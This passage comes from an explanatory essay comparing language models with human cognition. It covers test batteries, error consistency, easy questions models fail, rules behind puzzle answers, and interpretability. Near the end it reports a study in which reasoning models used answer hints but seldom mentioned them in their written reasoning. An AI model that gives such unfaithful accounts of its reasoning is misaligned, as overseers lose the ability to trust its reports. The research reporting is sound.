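Categories of human ability may not fit models at all. In HellaSwag, a test used in several of these studies, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short scene, such as a woman trying to wash a dog that keeps running away. Ilić and Gignac classed it as a test of fluid reasoning, while Burnell and colleagues labelled it domain knowledge. In Ilić and Gignac's data, it correlated at 0.95 with a reading test but at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two tests of fluid reasoning. The label reflects what a person might need to answer the questions, but the tests seem to group differently in models. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *CogBattery* that, across 54 models, standard psychological groupings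 of 13 tasks predicted scores no better than random groupings.

The *ADELE technical blog* concludes that AI may need a different range of tests from people, just as children and adults take different tests. It adds that psychologists needed decades to find a set of tests broad enough to measure human intelligence. Nobody has done the same work for models, which may be why one study found three factors and another found one.

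This is a good reason not to treat the ten scores as a description of how GPT-5's abilities are organized. It is a weaker objection to using them to judge a claim of human-level intelligence, because that claim already takes people as the standard. AI developers also can't rewrite an established theory of human intelligence to suit their products. And some gaps matter however abilities are categorized. For example, an assistant that can't remember yesterday's instructions will repeat the same mistakes today, whether or not "long-term memory storage" is a natural category for a machine.

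## Whether models find the same things hard and make the same mistakes

A person and a model can score the same in every ability and still fail on entirely different questions. If the order of difficulty is different for the model than for people, its users can't predict its failures from their own sense of what is hard.

### Measuring shared mistakes

Counting how often two test-takers agree is misleading, because any two who are usually right will agree on most questions by chance. Robert Geirhos and two colleagues dealt with this problem in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), a study of image recognition. They measured error consistency, which is how far two test-takers succeed and fail on the same items, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Their formula is Cohen's kappa, which psychologists use to compare the judgments of two raters:

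kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two test-takers agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. If their accuracies are p and q, the agreement expected by chance is p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q).

Suppose two test-takers each get 80 of 100 questions right. By chance, both would be right on 64 questions (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4 (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 92%, kappa is (0.92 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.75. They would agree least, on 60%, if they got none of the same questions wrong, which would make kappa −0.25.

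| Agreement | Both right | Both wrong | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 76 | 16 | 0.75 |
| 68% | 64 | 4 | 0 |
| 60% | 60 | 0 | −0.25 |

A model that makes human-like mistakes is easier to predict, but its mistakes are harder for people to correct. Suppose one of the two test-takers is a model and the other is a person who checks its answers. With a kappa of 0.75, the checker also misses 16 of the 20 questions the model gets wrong, so she will probably overlook most of its errors. With a kappa of −0.25, she knows the right answer to all 20.

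Kappa also counts two wrong answers as agreement even when the answers differ. A full comparison must therefore include which wrong answers the test-takers give, as well as which questions they get wrong.

Geirhos and his colleagues found that image-recognition networks made highly consistent errors with one another, but that their errors matched people's little more than would be expected by chance. They concluded that people and networks probably used very different strategies to recognise objects. Those networks weren't language models, and most recent studies of language models compare whole tasks or versions of a task rather than single items. These comparisons are coarser than kappa but cover far more abilities.

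### Likely words and unsafe easy questions

Early research found that a task can be hard for a language model for reasons that have little to do with how hard it is for people. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Tom McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "hello" becomes "uryyb". The procedure is the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely one. McCoy and colleagues traced this gap to the model's training, which rewarded predicting likely text.

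This affects people too, since someone decoding a proverb can guess the end of it. But a careful person can work letter by letter and decode nonsense just as accurately, though more slowly. The same team later tested o1, OpenAI's first model to reason at length before answering, and found a weaker form of the same tendency.

Lexin Zhou and colleagues compared what people and models find hard more directly in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). They gave several families of models tasks such as addition and anagrams, and graded every item by how hard people would expect it to be. The models failed more often on the items people would expect to be hard, so the two orders of difficulty partly matched. However, the models were not fully reliable at any level of difficulty, even the easiest. Larger models had improved mainly on the hard items,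 so they could do more difficult additions than smaller models but were still not reliable on simple ones.

Both studies cover models from 2024 or earlier, so their percentages are out of date. It is still worth asking whether newer models find the same items hard as people do, and whether they reliably get the easy ones right.

### Remembering and rearranging

In one test, Haznitrama and colleagues had ten models and 11 people search for tokens hidden in boxes. The player opens one box at a time, and each token they find moves to a box where it has not yet been. A good player never reopens a box they know is empty. People scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of all their moves, so nearly all of their difficulty was in remembering.

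The models always had the full record in their input, so they didn't have to remember anything. Several still scored close to zero on the harder version when the boxes appeared only as a picture. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when a text description accompanied the picture, although the text contained no new information. People did about equally well with text and pictures.

On another test, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, people did better with figures, while models did better with letters and symbols. Participants solved about 44% of the puzzles made of letters and symbols, whereas people in an earlier study had solved 81% of a set made of figures. The two sets contain different puzzles, so the size of this reversal is uncertain, but the result matches the box test, where pictures caused problems for models but not for people.

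Haznitrama and colleagues also ranked versions of their tests by difficulty for people and for models, and compared the rankings. The rankings of two typical participants had a correlation of 0.79. Gemini 3 Pro's ranking correlated just as strongly with people's, GPT-5's correlation was 0.72, and those of the other eight models were near zero or negative. They take this as a sign that the two leading models share some structure with human cognition.

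This conclusion may be too strong. The published p-values are consistent with a single ranking of ten versions, six of the box test and four of a card-sorting test. People scored higher on every version of the box test than on any version of card sorting, partly because the card-sorting score deducts points for guesses that nobody can avoid. If a model also scored higher on all six box versions, but the order of its scores within each test was random, its expected correlation with people would be 0.73, about as high as GPT-5's. So the result may show little more than that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, unlike most of the other models, can handle boxes in a picture.

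Hou and colleagues tested 54 models on 13 classic psychology tasks rewritten as text. They compared the results with data from the people in the original studies. The table shows some of the largest differences.

| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Nine digits repeated in order | 33% | 75% |
| Three digits repeated backwards | 96% | 61% |
| False alarms on ordinary letters | 7% | 33% |
| Extra errors when word and colour conflict | 5 points | 37 points |
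| Correct answers on false-belief stories | 98% | 77% |

As in the box test, people fail at remembering information, while models fail at using information they already have. The digit results show this most clearly. Nine digits are more than most people can hold in memory, but a model can copy them because they are still in its input. Reversing three digits is trivial for a person but evidently was not for many of these models.

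In one task, letters appear one after another and the test-taker says whether each matches the letter two places earlier. Psychologists include lures, which are letters that occurred recently but at the wrong distance. Lures cause more false alarms (reports of a match where there is none) than other non-matching letters do, in both people and models. But the models also reported matches for a third of the ordinary non-matching letters, where people rarely go wrong, and they accepted lures almost as often as true matches. Checking only whether lures cause more false alarms would therefore miss large differences between the models' errors and people's.

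The word-and-colour task is the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, a mismatch they find a little distracting. In the text version, a label gives the colour instead of ink. When the label and the word conflicted, the models answered with the word in 38% of cases, compared with 4% for people.

These comparisons have serious limits. Nobody gave the text versions to people, so some of the differences may come from rewriting the tasks as text. The panel also contains no closed models, and only nine of its 54 models have 27 billion parameters or more. Among those nine, the Stroop gap shrinks to about 4 points and may not exist, but the excess of false alarms on ordinary letters is still 35 points. Some of the unhuman errors therefore occur mainly in small models, but apparently not all of them do.

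Hou and colleagues also examined whether models can tell which of their answers are likely to be wrong. If we pick one correct and one incorrect answer at random, a person's stated confidence is higher for the correct one about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. For the models the figure was 57%, where 50% is chance. The probabilities that the models assigned to the two possible answers did much better, at about 71% for the 48 models where this could be calculated. These probabilities therefore contain useful information about which answers are doubtful, but the models' stated confidence reflects little of it.

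### Questions that small children can answer

Children learn to understand other people in a fairly regular order. A toddler learns that someone else may like a food she dislikes. Later she learns that a person who has looked into a box knows what is in it, and later still that people can hide their feelings. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 46 kinds of questions about what other people see, know, want and feel, and compared the results with this order.

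Many models did best on questions about hidden emotions, which children learn to answer last. Qwen-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, scored 71% on these questions and 5% on the question about food preferences. GPT-5.1, one of the strongest models in the study, scored 96% on hidden emotions but 62% on judging whether someone knows about a thing based on whether they have seen it.

Models did worst on questions about perception, such as what a scene looks like from another person's position, with a median accuracy of about 20%. Guessing among the four options would have produced 25%, so the lower score suggests that the models tend to choose a plausible wrong option. The experts who wrote the answer key agreed completely on these questions.

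Two trained graduate students answered each question, and the team revised or dropped questions on which they differed. Their agreement, the only human result in the study, shows that the questions had a clear answer for careful adults, but it doesn't measure how well ordinary people or children would score. Answering a written multiple-choice question about a box is also a different task from watching somebody look into one. A two-year-old couldn't do the written version, so the order in which children learn these things isn't necessarily the order of difficulty for adults who read about them.

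Tong and colleagues interpret the pattern as an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are easy for people, especially perceptual ones, are often hard for machines. The pattern also fits the explanation suggested by the stories about transparent bags, that models are weakest on what people take for granted. Writers describe hidden feelings at length but seldom explain that a woman who has looked into a box knows what it contains.

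### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the most systematic collection of easy questions that models get wrong. They began with social-media posts in which users showed new models failing at elementary tasks, and grouped these failures under 23 narrow abilities, including simple arithmetic, everyday physics and obeying an instruction not to do something. They then wrote new questions, so that no model could have seen them. Each question had to be easy to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and a wrong answer had to look absurd from an otherwise capable model. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

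The finished exam has 136 families of prompts. Each family has a seed question and three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and scored them in several ways, which give very different impressions of the five best.

| Measure | Five best models |
|---|---|
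| Correct on a single try | 96–98% |
| One success in four tries is enough | 100% |
| Every try at every variant must succeed | 80.5–92.4% (average 85.8%) |

According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score under the strict rule, at 92.4%. Weaker models lose far more. In a selection of 12 models, all scored at least 98.5% when one success was enough, but the lowest fell to 18.6% when every try had to succeed. These models can do nearly all of the tasks, but they can't be relied on to do them every time.

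To pass a family under the strict rule, a model has to give 16 correct answers in a row, four to each of four variants. If its errors were independent, a model with 98% accuracy would pass 0.98<sup>16</sup>, or 72%, of families, and one with 96% accuracy would pass 52%. The five best models passed considerably more than independent errors would predict, so their errors cluster.

A model that is right 97% of the time makes roughly 65 errors in the 2,176 answers. If those errors were scattered at random, about 52 of the 136 families would contain at least one. An average of 85.8% means that only about 19 do, with three or four errors in each. The models' failures are therefore concentrated in particular weak spots, where they still usually answer correctly.

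Most of the weak spots involve visual perception, which accounts for 73% of all the wrong answers. Letting a model reason for longer helps much less there than on text. This makes sense if the model has misread the picture, because further reasoning about a wrong description seldom corrects it. These results agree with those of the box test, which used entirely different tasks.

Neither the summary of results by Kelly and colleagues nor Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* gives a score for people, which may be below 100%. Kelly and colleagues describe the tasks as ones that "a majority of humans can complete", which is a modest standard. People get bored and careless, and under the strict rule a single slip fails a whole family. Someone who got 99% of such questions right, with independent errors, would complete only 0.99<sup>16</sup>, or 85%, of the families,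 slightly less than the average of the five best models. So the exam does not show that these models are less reliable than people on easy questions.

The exam is better evidence that models and people make different mistakes. A tired person might misread any of the questions, while a model's errors are repeatedly of the same few types. But the exam includes only questions that looked easy for people and on which at least one of five models had failed in four tries, so every question was selected for a mismatch between the two. Somebody could make a similar exam against people out of optical illusions. Nearly everyone would be fooled by two equal lines drawn to look unequal, while a program that counts pixels would easily measure them correctly. Such an exam would prove that human vision has weak spots, but not that they are common.

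Google reports that leading models have made significant progress on the exam over six months. Part of this progress may come from how the questions were selected. A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time has a 34% chance of failing at least once in four tries, which would qualify the question for the exam. On its next attempt, the same model has a 90% chance of getting the question right, even if it hasn't improved. A fair measure of progress would need easy questions chosen without regard to whether models fail them.

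Google is also running a competition until 15 December in which the public submits everyday questions that models still get wrong. The new questions will keep the exam difficult, but scores could stay flat even as models make such mistakes less often in ordinary use.

### Mistakes that models share with people

Models make some of the same mistakes as people. For example, many people accept the argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. Few people would accept the same argument with "cats" in place of "flowers". Psychologists call this effect of subject matter on how people judge logic a content effect.

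Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues gave several kinds of reasoning problem to people and to language models in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024). Both did better when the content supported the logic and worse when the two conflicted. The models' confidence in their answers was also related to how long people took to respond.

The similarity did not hold on the Wason selection task. In this task, each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the goal is to choose the cards that must be turned over to test a rule such as "if there is a D on one side, there is a 3 on the other". The correct choice is the D and any number other than 3. People usually turn over the 3, which can't refute the rule. The large models did much better than the people, and when they failed, they made different mistakes.

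Hou and colleagues found that models make another human error. After studying a list of words such as "bed", "tired" and "dream", people often claim to have seen "sleep" when it wasn't on the list. People falsely recognized such related words 46 percentage points more often than unrelated ones. The gap averaged 16 points across all 54 models, but among the 21 that could clearly distinguish studied words from new ones it was about 40, close to the human figure.

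People and models can make the same mistake for different reasons, and error patterns alone can't show which reason applies. A person accepts the argument about roses because she knows that roses are flowers. A model might accept it for that reason, or because "roses are flowers" is a more likely string of words than "roses are not flowers", which would be the same effect McCoy and his colleagues found with the cipher.

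Human-like errors can also be temporary. In a 2023 article, Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski tested language models on trick questions, such as how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5. They reported that the tempting wrong answers became more common as models grew larger, then largely disappeared with ChatGPT. If the models had been becoming more like people, the errors should have stayed.

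### Whether newer models are closer to people

*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on the trend. It reran 258 psychology experiments on 50 models from the two years up to April 2026. Most of the questions have no correct answer, such as how much each of several people is to blame for an accident. The researchers therefore measured R<sup>2</sup>, the square of the correlation between a model's average answers and people's average answers across questions. For the human standard, they compared one half of the participants with the other.

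| Material | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

The human figures are somewhat inflated, because both halves of the participants took part in the same study. A fairer comparison uses 521 new people, whom the team recruited for 15 of the experiments. Their answers matched the original ones with an R<sup>2</sup> of 0.84, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.62, which is still a clear gap. The measure can also overstate how closely models match people, since a model that rated everybody 20 points more blameworthy than people do could still get a perfect score.

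Newer models fit people's answers better than older ones, but this fit has improved much more slowly than scores on science, mathematics and coding tests. Model size seems to explain most of the improvement. When Wu and colleagues controlled for size among models whose size is public, a later release date made no reliable difference on text or images and only a small one on video. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were still least human-like on physical reasoning.

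Wu and colleagues found no sign that models differ from people because they are better at the tasks. In the 11 experiments with published accuracy scores, people got 79% right and Gemini 73%. Gemini's answers were also most like people's in the experiments where it did best relative to them. Eleven experiments are few, but the result is what we would expect of a model at or below human level, whose answers become more like people's as it stops failing at things people can do.

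Above the human level, further gains in accuracy instead make a model less like people. For example, a model that no longer falls for the bat-and-ball problem differs from most people, who do. If a person and a model both score 80%, their kappa can be as high as 1. If the model improves to 90%, kappa can't exceed 0.62, even when the person also fails every question the model gets wrong. At 98%, the limit is 0.15.

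The direction of change therefore depends on the field. In judgments about blame, physical events and other everyday matters, models are still moving towards the human pattern, though slowly, and pictures and video limit their progress. The larger models in Hou and colleagues' study avoided some of the strange errors that small ones made, but they were not consistently closer to people overall. In mathematics and formal logic, where the best models now make fewer mistakes than most people, further progress takes them away from the human pattern. Someone who uses a model for both would see fewer absurd failures every year, but the model's remaining errors in mathematics would become a poorer guide to what people find hard.

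## Whether right answers come from human-like reasoning

Two people can reach the same right answer by different methods. Suppose a teacher asks two pupils to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. One adds them one at a time. The other notices that the numbers form 50 pairs that each make 101 (1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on), so the total is 50 × 101. Both write 5,050, and the teacher can't tell from the answers who used which method. She could ask them, or set them the sum of the numbers up to a million, which only the second pupil is likely to finish.

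The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing system, as Keller and Eisenmann explain. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the procedure it follows, and the implementational level is its physical parts, such as neurons or chips. A benchmark score is mainly evidence about the computational level, while the claim that a model reasons like a person is about the algorithmic level. Engineers know a model's chips and matrix multiplications in full detail, but training sets its billions of parameters automatically, so they often can't say what procedure those multiplications carry out.

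### Rules that fit by accident

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined how AI models solve grid puzzles by asking them for both the finished grid and the rule behind it. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a set of 480 in the style of ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle is about one of 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside, and its designers meant it to be easy for people. An earlier study, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023), found that GPT-4 was still far behind people on these puzzles. The newer study tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers judged whether each rule expressed the intended concept, fitted the examples in some unintended way, or didn't fit them at all.

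In one puzzle, each example shows several coloured shapes, and the top and bottom shapes disappear. A human participant wrote, "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only", and Claude's rule was much the same. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. The models received the grids as text, with an arbitrary number from 0 to 9 for each colour. In the examples, the two shapes that disappear happen to come first in Gemini's order, so its rule fits every example, but its answer for the test grid was wrong. Repainting the shapes might change which ones Gemini's rule removes, but it would not change the answer of a person who had understood the puzzle.

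An unintended rule can also lead to the right answer. In another puzzle, the solution is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude chose the second least common colour, which happened to be correct. The table shows how often this happened when the models had a medium amount of reasoning and could run programs. The last three columns break down only the correct grids.

| Test-taker | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended or wrong rule | Unclear or missing rule |
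|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 74% | 7% | 19% |
| o3 | 76% | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 72% | 28% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 80% | 19% | 1% |

o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but more than a quarter of its correct answers came with a rule that missed the idea the puzzle was designed to test. The same was true of 7% of people's correct answers.

The human figure is uncertain because of the unclear rules in the last column. If all of them were unintended or wrong, the share for people would be 26%, about the same as o3's. This is unlikely, since people who wrote a clear rule nearly always gave the intended one. People also wrote mostly about shapes, squares and lines, while the models wrote more about cells, rows and values. More importantly, people saw the puzzles as pictures. Someone given only rows of numbers might also look for patterns in the numbers,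 and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this.

When the models got the puzzles as pictures, accuracy understated how often they found the intended rule. o3 produced the correct grid for 29% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%. For Gemini, the figures were 6% and 24%. The models often found the rule but misjudged the size of the grid or put a shape in slightly the wrong place.

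In a preliminary test of the newer GPT-5.2, the same team replaced the colour numbers with symbols such as "!" and "?". The puzzles were otherwise unchanged, but the model's average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. Beger and colleagues conclude that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model to the usual numbers. Rows of punctuation may also be harder for a model to read. GPT-5.2 still solved about two-thirds of the easier ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with symbols, so most of its success there did not depend on the numbers.

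### Ten tries at the same rule

Having someone apply a rule many times is a better test of whether they have understood it. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles for the 16 ConceptARC concepts, and checked 1,600 of the puzzles by hand. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids that follow the same rule. Because the puzzles are new, the models can't have seen them in training.

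Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the eight language models, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. A solver that either fully understood a rule or missed it, and made no mistakes in applying it, would solve all ten grids or hardly any. Qwen3.5-27B solved some but not all of the grids in 70% of the puzzles. It may have found a partial rule that works for some grids, or found the right rule and misapplied it. These results don't distinguish between the two explanations, but Beger's experiments with pictures show that correct rules do get misapplied.

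Some of the failures could be due to faulty puzzles, but at least one model solved all ten grids in 69% of the puzzles, so most are solvable. There is no human score for the new set. The models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and the largest had 120 billion parameters. The leading closed models may be much more consistent.

Mondorf and colleagues also trained a network with only 18 million parameters on these puzzles. With three examples of each rule, it solved all ten grids in 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it solved all ten in 58%, more than any of the large models did with three. This suggests that the small network learned partial rules from three examples and needed more to rule them out. People usually need only two or three examples for puzzles of this kind, and needing so few may be the most human part of how they solve them.

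### Adding without carrying

Stated rules are useful evidence only if they describe what the model did. Beger and colleagues checked whether the rules agreed with the grids, and found that they did in more than 90% of cases. But a model's explanation can agree with its answer and still describe a method the model didn't use.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku produces particular answers. They built a stand-in for the network from parts that are easier to interpret, identified which parts influenced an answer, and tested many of their explanations by suppressing parts of the real model.

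For 36 + 59, researchers found that the model uses two routes in parallel. One estimates the size of the total. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the total ends in 5. The model needs both routes to get the exact answer. If the first route puts the total between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, because that is the only number in the range that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of adding during training. The school method also gives 95, so checking the explanation against the answer would not reveal that the model had used a different method.

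This weakens Beger's evidence for human-like solutions more than the evidence for strange rules. A model that outputs the intended rule and the right grid may have reached that grid by another method. But if it outputs a strange rule and then makes exactly the mistake that rule implies, it is much more likely to have used the rule. The share of human-like solutions could therefore be lower than the stated rules suggest.

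The part that handles 6 and 9 also became active in other settings, such as a list of references in which the model had to work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number, so the two routes are not a list of memorised sums. The method is not completely foreign to people either. Many would add 36 and 60 and then take away 1, though unlike the model, they could usually say that this was what they did.

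The addition study covers one small model that answered immediately, without writing out steps. Models trained to reason can write out the school method line by line. When they do, each line influences the next, so the written method is at least part of how they reach the answer. Lindsey and colleagues also say the tracing technique gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are among the successes.

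A model's internal state can also reveal something closer to human abstraction. Mondorf and colleagues recorded the internal state of Qwen3.5-27B after it had read a puzzle's three examples. They then checked whether this state was closer to the state for another puzzle with the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, than to the state for a puzzle with a different operation. In the network's middle layers, it was closer 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%, and 72% of the time when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. So the model groups puzzles by the operation they require, even when the scenes have little in common. It grouped them less clearly by ConceptARC's concepts, at 65%. These results are correlations, so they don't show that the model uses the grouping to solve a puzzle. Researchers could test that by altering the internal state and checking whether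 the answer changes.

Models may resemble people more broadly in how they share information between their parts. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported representations with features of a global workspace, an idea from the psychologist Bernard Baars's theory of the human mind. In this theory, many specialised processes work in parallel, and a small amount of information enters a shared workspace where all of them can use it, including the processes behind speech. People can report what is in the workspace but not how the specialised processes work, which is why nobody can say how they recognise a friend's face. If models have something similar, it might help explain why a model can state its answer to a sum but not how it reached that answer. A model could then resemble people in its overall organisation but add numbers differently.

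### Defining a concept and using it

Teachers often check whether a pupil understands a concept by asking for a definition. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that this works for people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, and do so consistently. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define a haiku wrongly and make the same mistake when writing one. A few well-chosen questions can therefore expose every misunderstanding that people actually have. The paper calls the smallest such set of questions a keystone.

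Questions that are enough to show that a person understands a concept may not be enough for a model. Suppose a model correctly defines a haiku as having lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, but the haikus it generates have lines of various lengths. If no person ever misunderstood haikus in this way, examiners would have had no reason to test for it, and the model could pass an exam made for people without understanding the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin is said to have built to impress a Russian empress.

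"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined 94% of the concepts correctly. After defining a concept correctly, a model had to recognise examples of it, write a new one, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. It then completed an ABAB poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and when asked, it recognised that the word didn't fit the scheme.

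The published failure rates are 55% for recognising examples and 40% each for writing and editing them. The models got about 28% of the recognition questions wrong, but the researchers doubled the error rate so that 100% would mean guessing, which would get half of these yes-or-no questions right. A blog post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, undoes the same doubling in the paper's second experiment, where a model writes a question related to one it has answered correctly, answers it, and then grades its own answer. This lowers the failure rate from 62% to 31%, which is still high. A slip in answering or grading also counts as a failure, so some of these failures may not reflect misunderstanding.

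Nobody gave people the same tasks, so Mancoridis and colleagues rely on examples of mistakes that, in their view, no person who understood the concept would make. The rhyme example is convincing, but others are less so. For the psychological biases, the models judged 40 internet forum posts, and their answers were scored against labels by behavioural scientists. Many psychology students could define the sunk cost fallacy (carrying on with something because of what one has already spent on it) and still disagree with an expert about whether a given post shows it.

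Even in people, a correct definition is also doubtful evidence of understanding, since a pupil can learn one by heart. The researchers therefore required several correct classifications as well as the definition. Models that met this stricter condition did only modestly better on further questions, so memorized definitions don't fully explain the gap.

Some of these failures are disappearing. When the researchers had models judge examples the models had written themselves, GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, but o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, did so less than 2% of the time. On questions the models wrote for themselves, though, o3-mini failed more often than GPT-4o (33% against 23%), so a model can have a consistent idea of a rhyme and still make mistakes elsewhere.

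Similar gaps appear in technical fields. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) tests models on calculations where the usual method gives a wrong result, and works out in advance what that result would be. Many formulas hold only within certain limits. For example, replacing the sine of an angle with the angle itself (in radians) gives an error of about 0.1% at 5 degrees but 21% at 60 degrees. Models solved only 42% of the tasks that depended on such a limit. In the clearest case, seven of nine model set-ups returned exactly the predicted wrong number. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a rule identified afterwards, because a model is unlikely to produce that number by chance. In another case, a model correctly described a quantity as an average over a layer, then used it in the calculation as if it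 applied to the surface. Reasoning made such failures less common but did not eliminate them.

*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models notice errors inserted into technical definitions. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one simpler model had rejected. Sometimes a reasoning model mentioned the problem in its written reasoning and then approved the definition anyway, so that reasoning apparently did not decide the answer. Some of the false definitions would fool a careful person too. In one, a standby part takes over when a failure occurs, and the only change is that the words "in a primary element" are missing, which a human reader might well supply without noticing.

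### Predicting what people will do

Predicting what people will do, including their mistakes, could also be evidence that a model thinks the way they do. Marcel Binz and colleagues built Centaur to make such predictions and described it in *Nature* in 2025. They converted 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and over 10 million choices, into text and trained Meta's Llama 3.1 on it to predict each choice.

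In one common type of experiment, a participant chooses again and again between two slot machines and sees what each choice pays. Psychologists usually describe such learning with a short formula:

new estimate = old estimate + rate × (payout − old estimate)

If someone expects 50 points from a machine, gets 70, and has a learning rate of 0.2, her new estimate is 50 + 0.2 × 20, or 54. The formula is a theory about what goes on in her head, and the learning rate is how strongly a surprise affects her.

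In nearly all the experiments, Centaur predicted the choices of participants outside its training data better than the specialised formulas did. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task or added a third slot machine. Its internal activity matched brain scans better than the original Llama's did, although it was not trained on brain data. Binz and colleagues regard it as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition.

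Critics accept many of Centaur's predictions but not the conclusion that it reaches them as people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur on tasks where people have firm limits. It could repeat 256 digits, while people manage about seven, and it could give reaction times of one millisecond, which is faster than human nerves allow. If Centaur predicted people's choices because it shared their memory and speed, it should have the same limits.

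Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the task description with an instruction to always choose option J. A participant who read this would choose J. On some tasks, Centaur still predicted what people had chosen in the original experiment, so it can't have been relying on an understanding of the instructions. It had probably learned patterns in the sequences of choices, such as a tendency to repeat a choice that has been rewarded. These patterns are real features of human behaviour, and they may be all a psychologist needs to pilot an experiment. But a model can use them to predict people's choices without capturing why people make them.

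In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could reproduce how particular people think. They collected papers by 217 AI researchers and had each model work out how a given researcher would approach a new topic, with or without access to that person's papers on earlier topics. A second model rated, from 1 to 5, how well the result matched the researcher's assumptions, strategy, logic, wording and dislikes. The table gives the average of these five ratings for two of the tested models.

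| Information about the researcher | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.09 | 3.52 |
| Somebody else's papers | 2.88 | 3.36 |
| The researcher's papers on earlier topics | 3.12 | 3.56 |
| The researcher's actual reasoning on the new topic | 3.71 | 4.17 |

The researcher's earlier papers made almost no difference to the ratings. Somebody else's papers lowered them, so the models did respond to what they read, but they don't seem to have picked up a style of thinking that carries over to a new topic. There may also have been little to pick up. The introduction to a scientific paper is a polished account, often written long after the work, and a researcher who changes topic may also change approach. No one has shown that the researcher's close colleagues would do better at the task.

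### People take shortcuts too

Most of this evidence compares models with an ideal reasoner who finds the intended rule, applies it every time and describes it accurately, which real people often fail to do. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that part of human thought, the quick and intuitive kind that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called fast thinking, resembles what reasoning models do. It adds that people also form expectations from past experience and would make mistakes on many of the problems that researchers set for models.

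People are also bad at reporting their own reasoning. In an experiment from the 1970s, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. They gave reasons such as the quality of the knit. None mentioned the position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

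In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did something similar with models. They added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. By that measure, the models reported what had influenced them more often than Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did.

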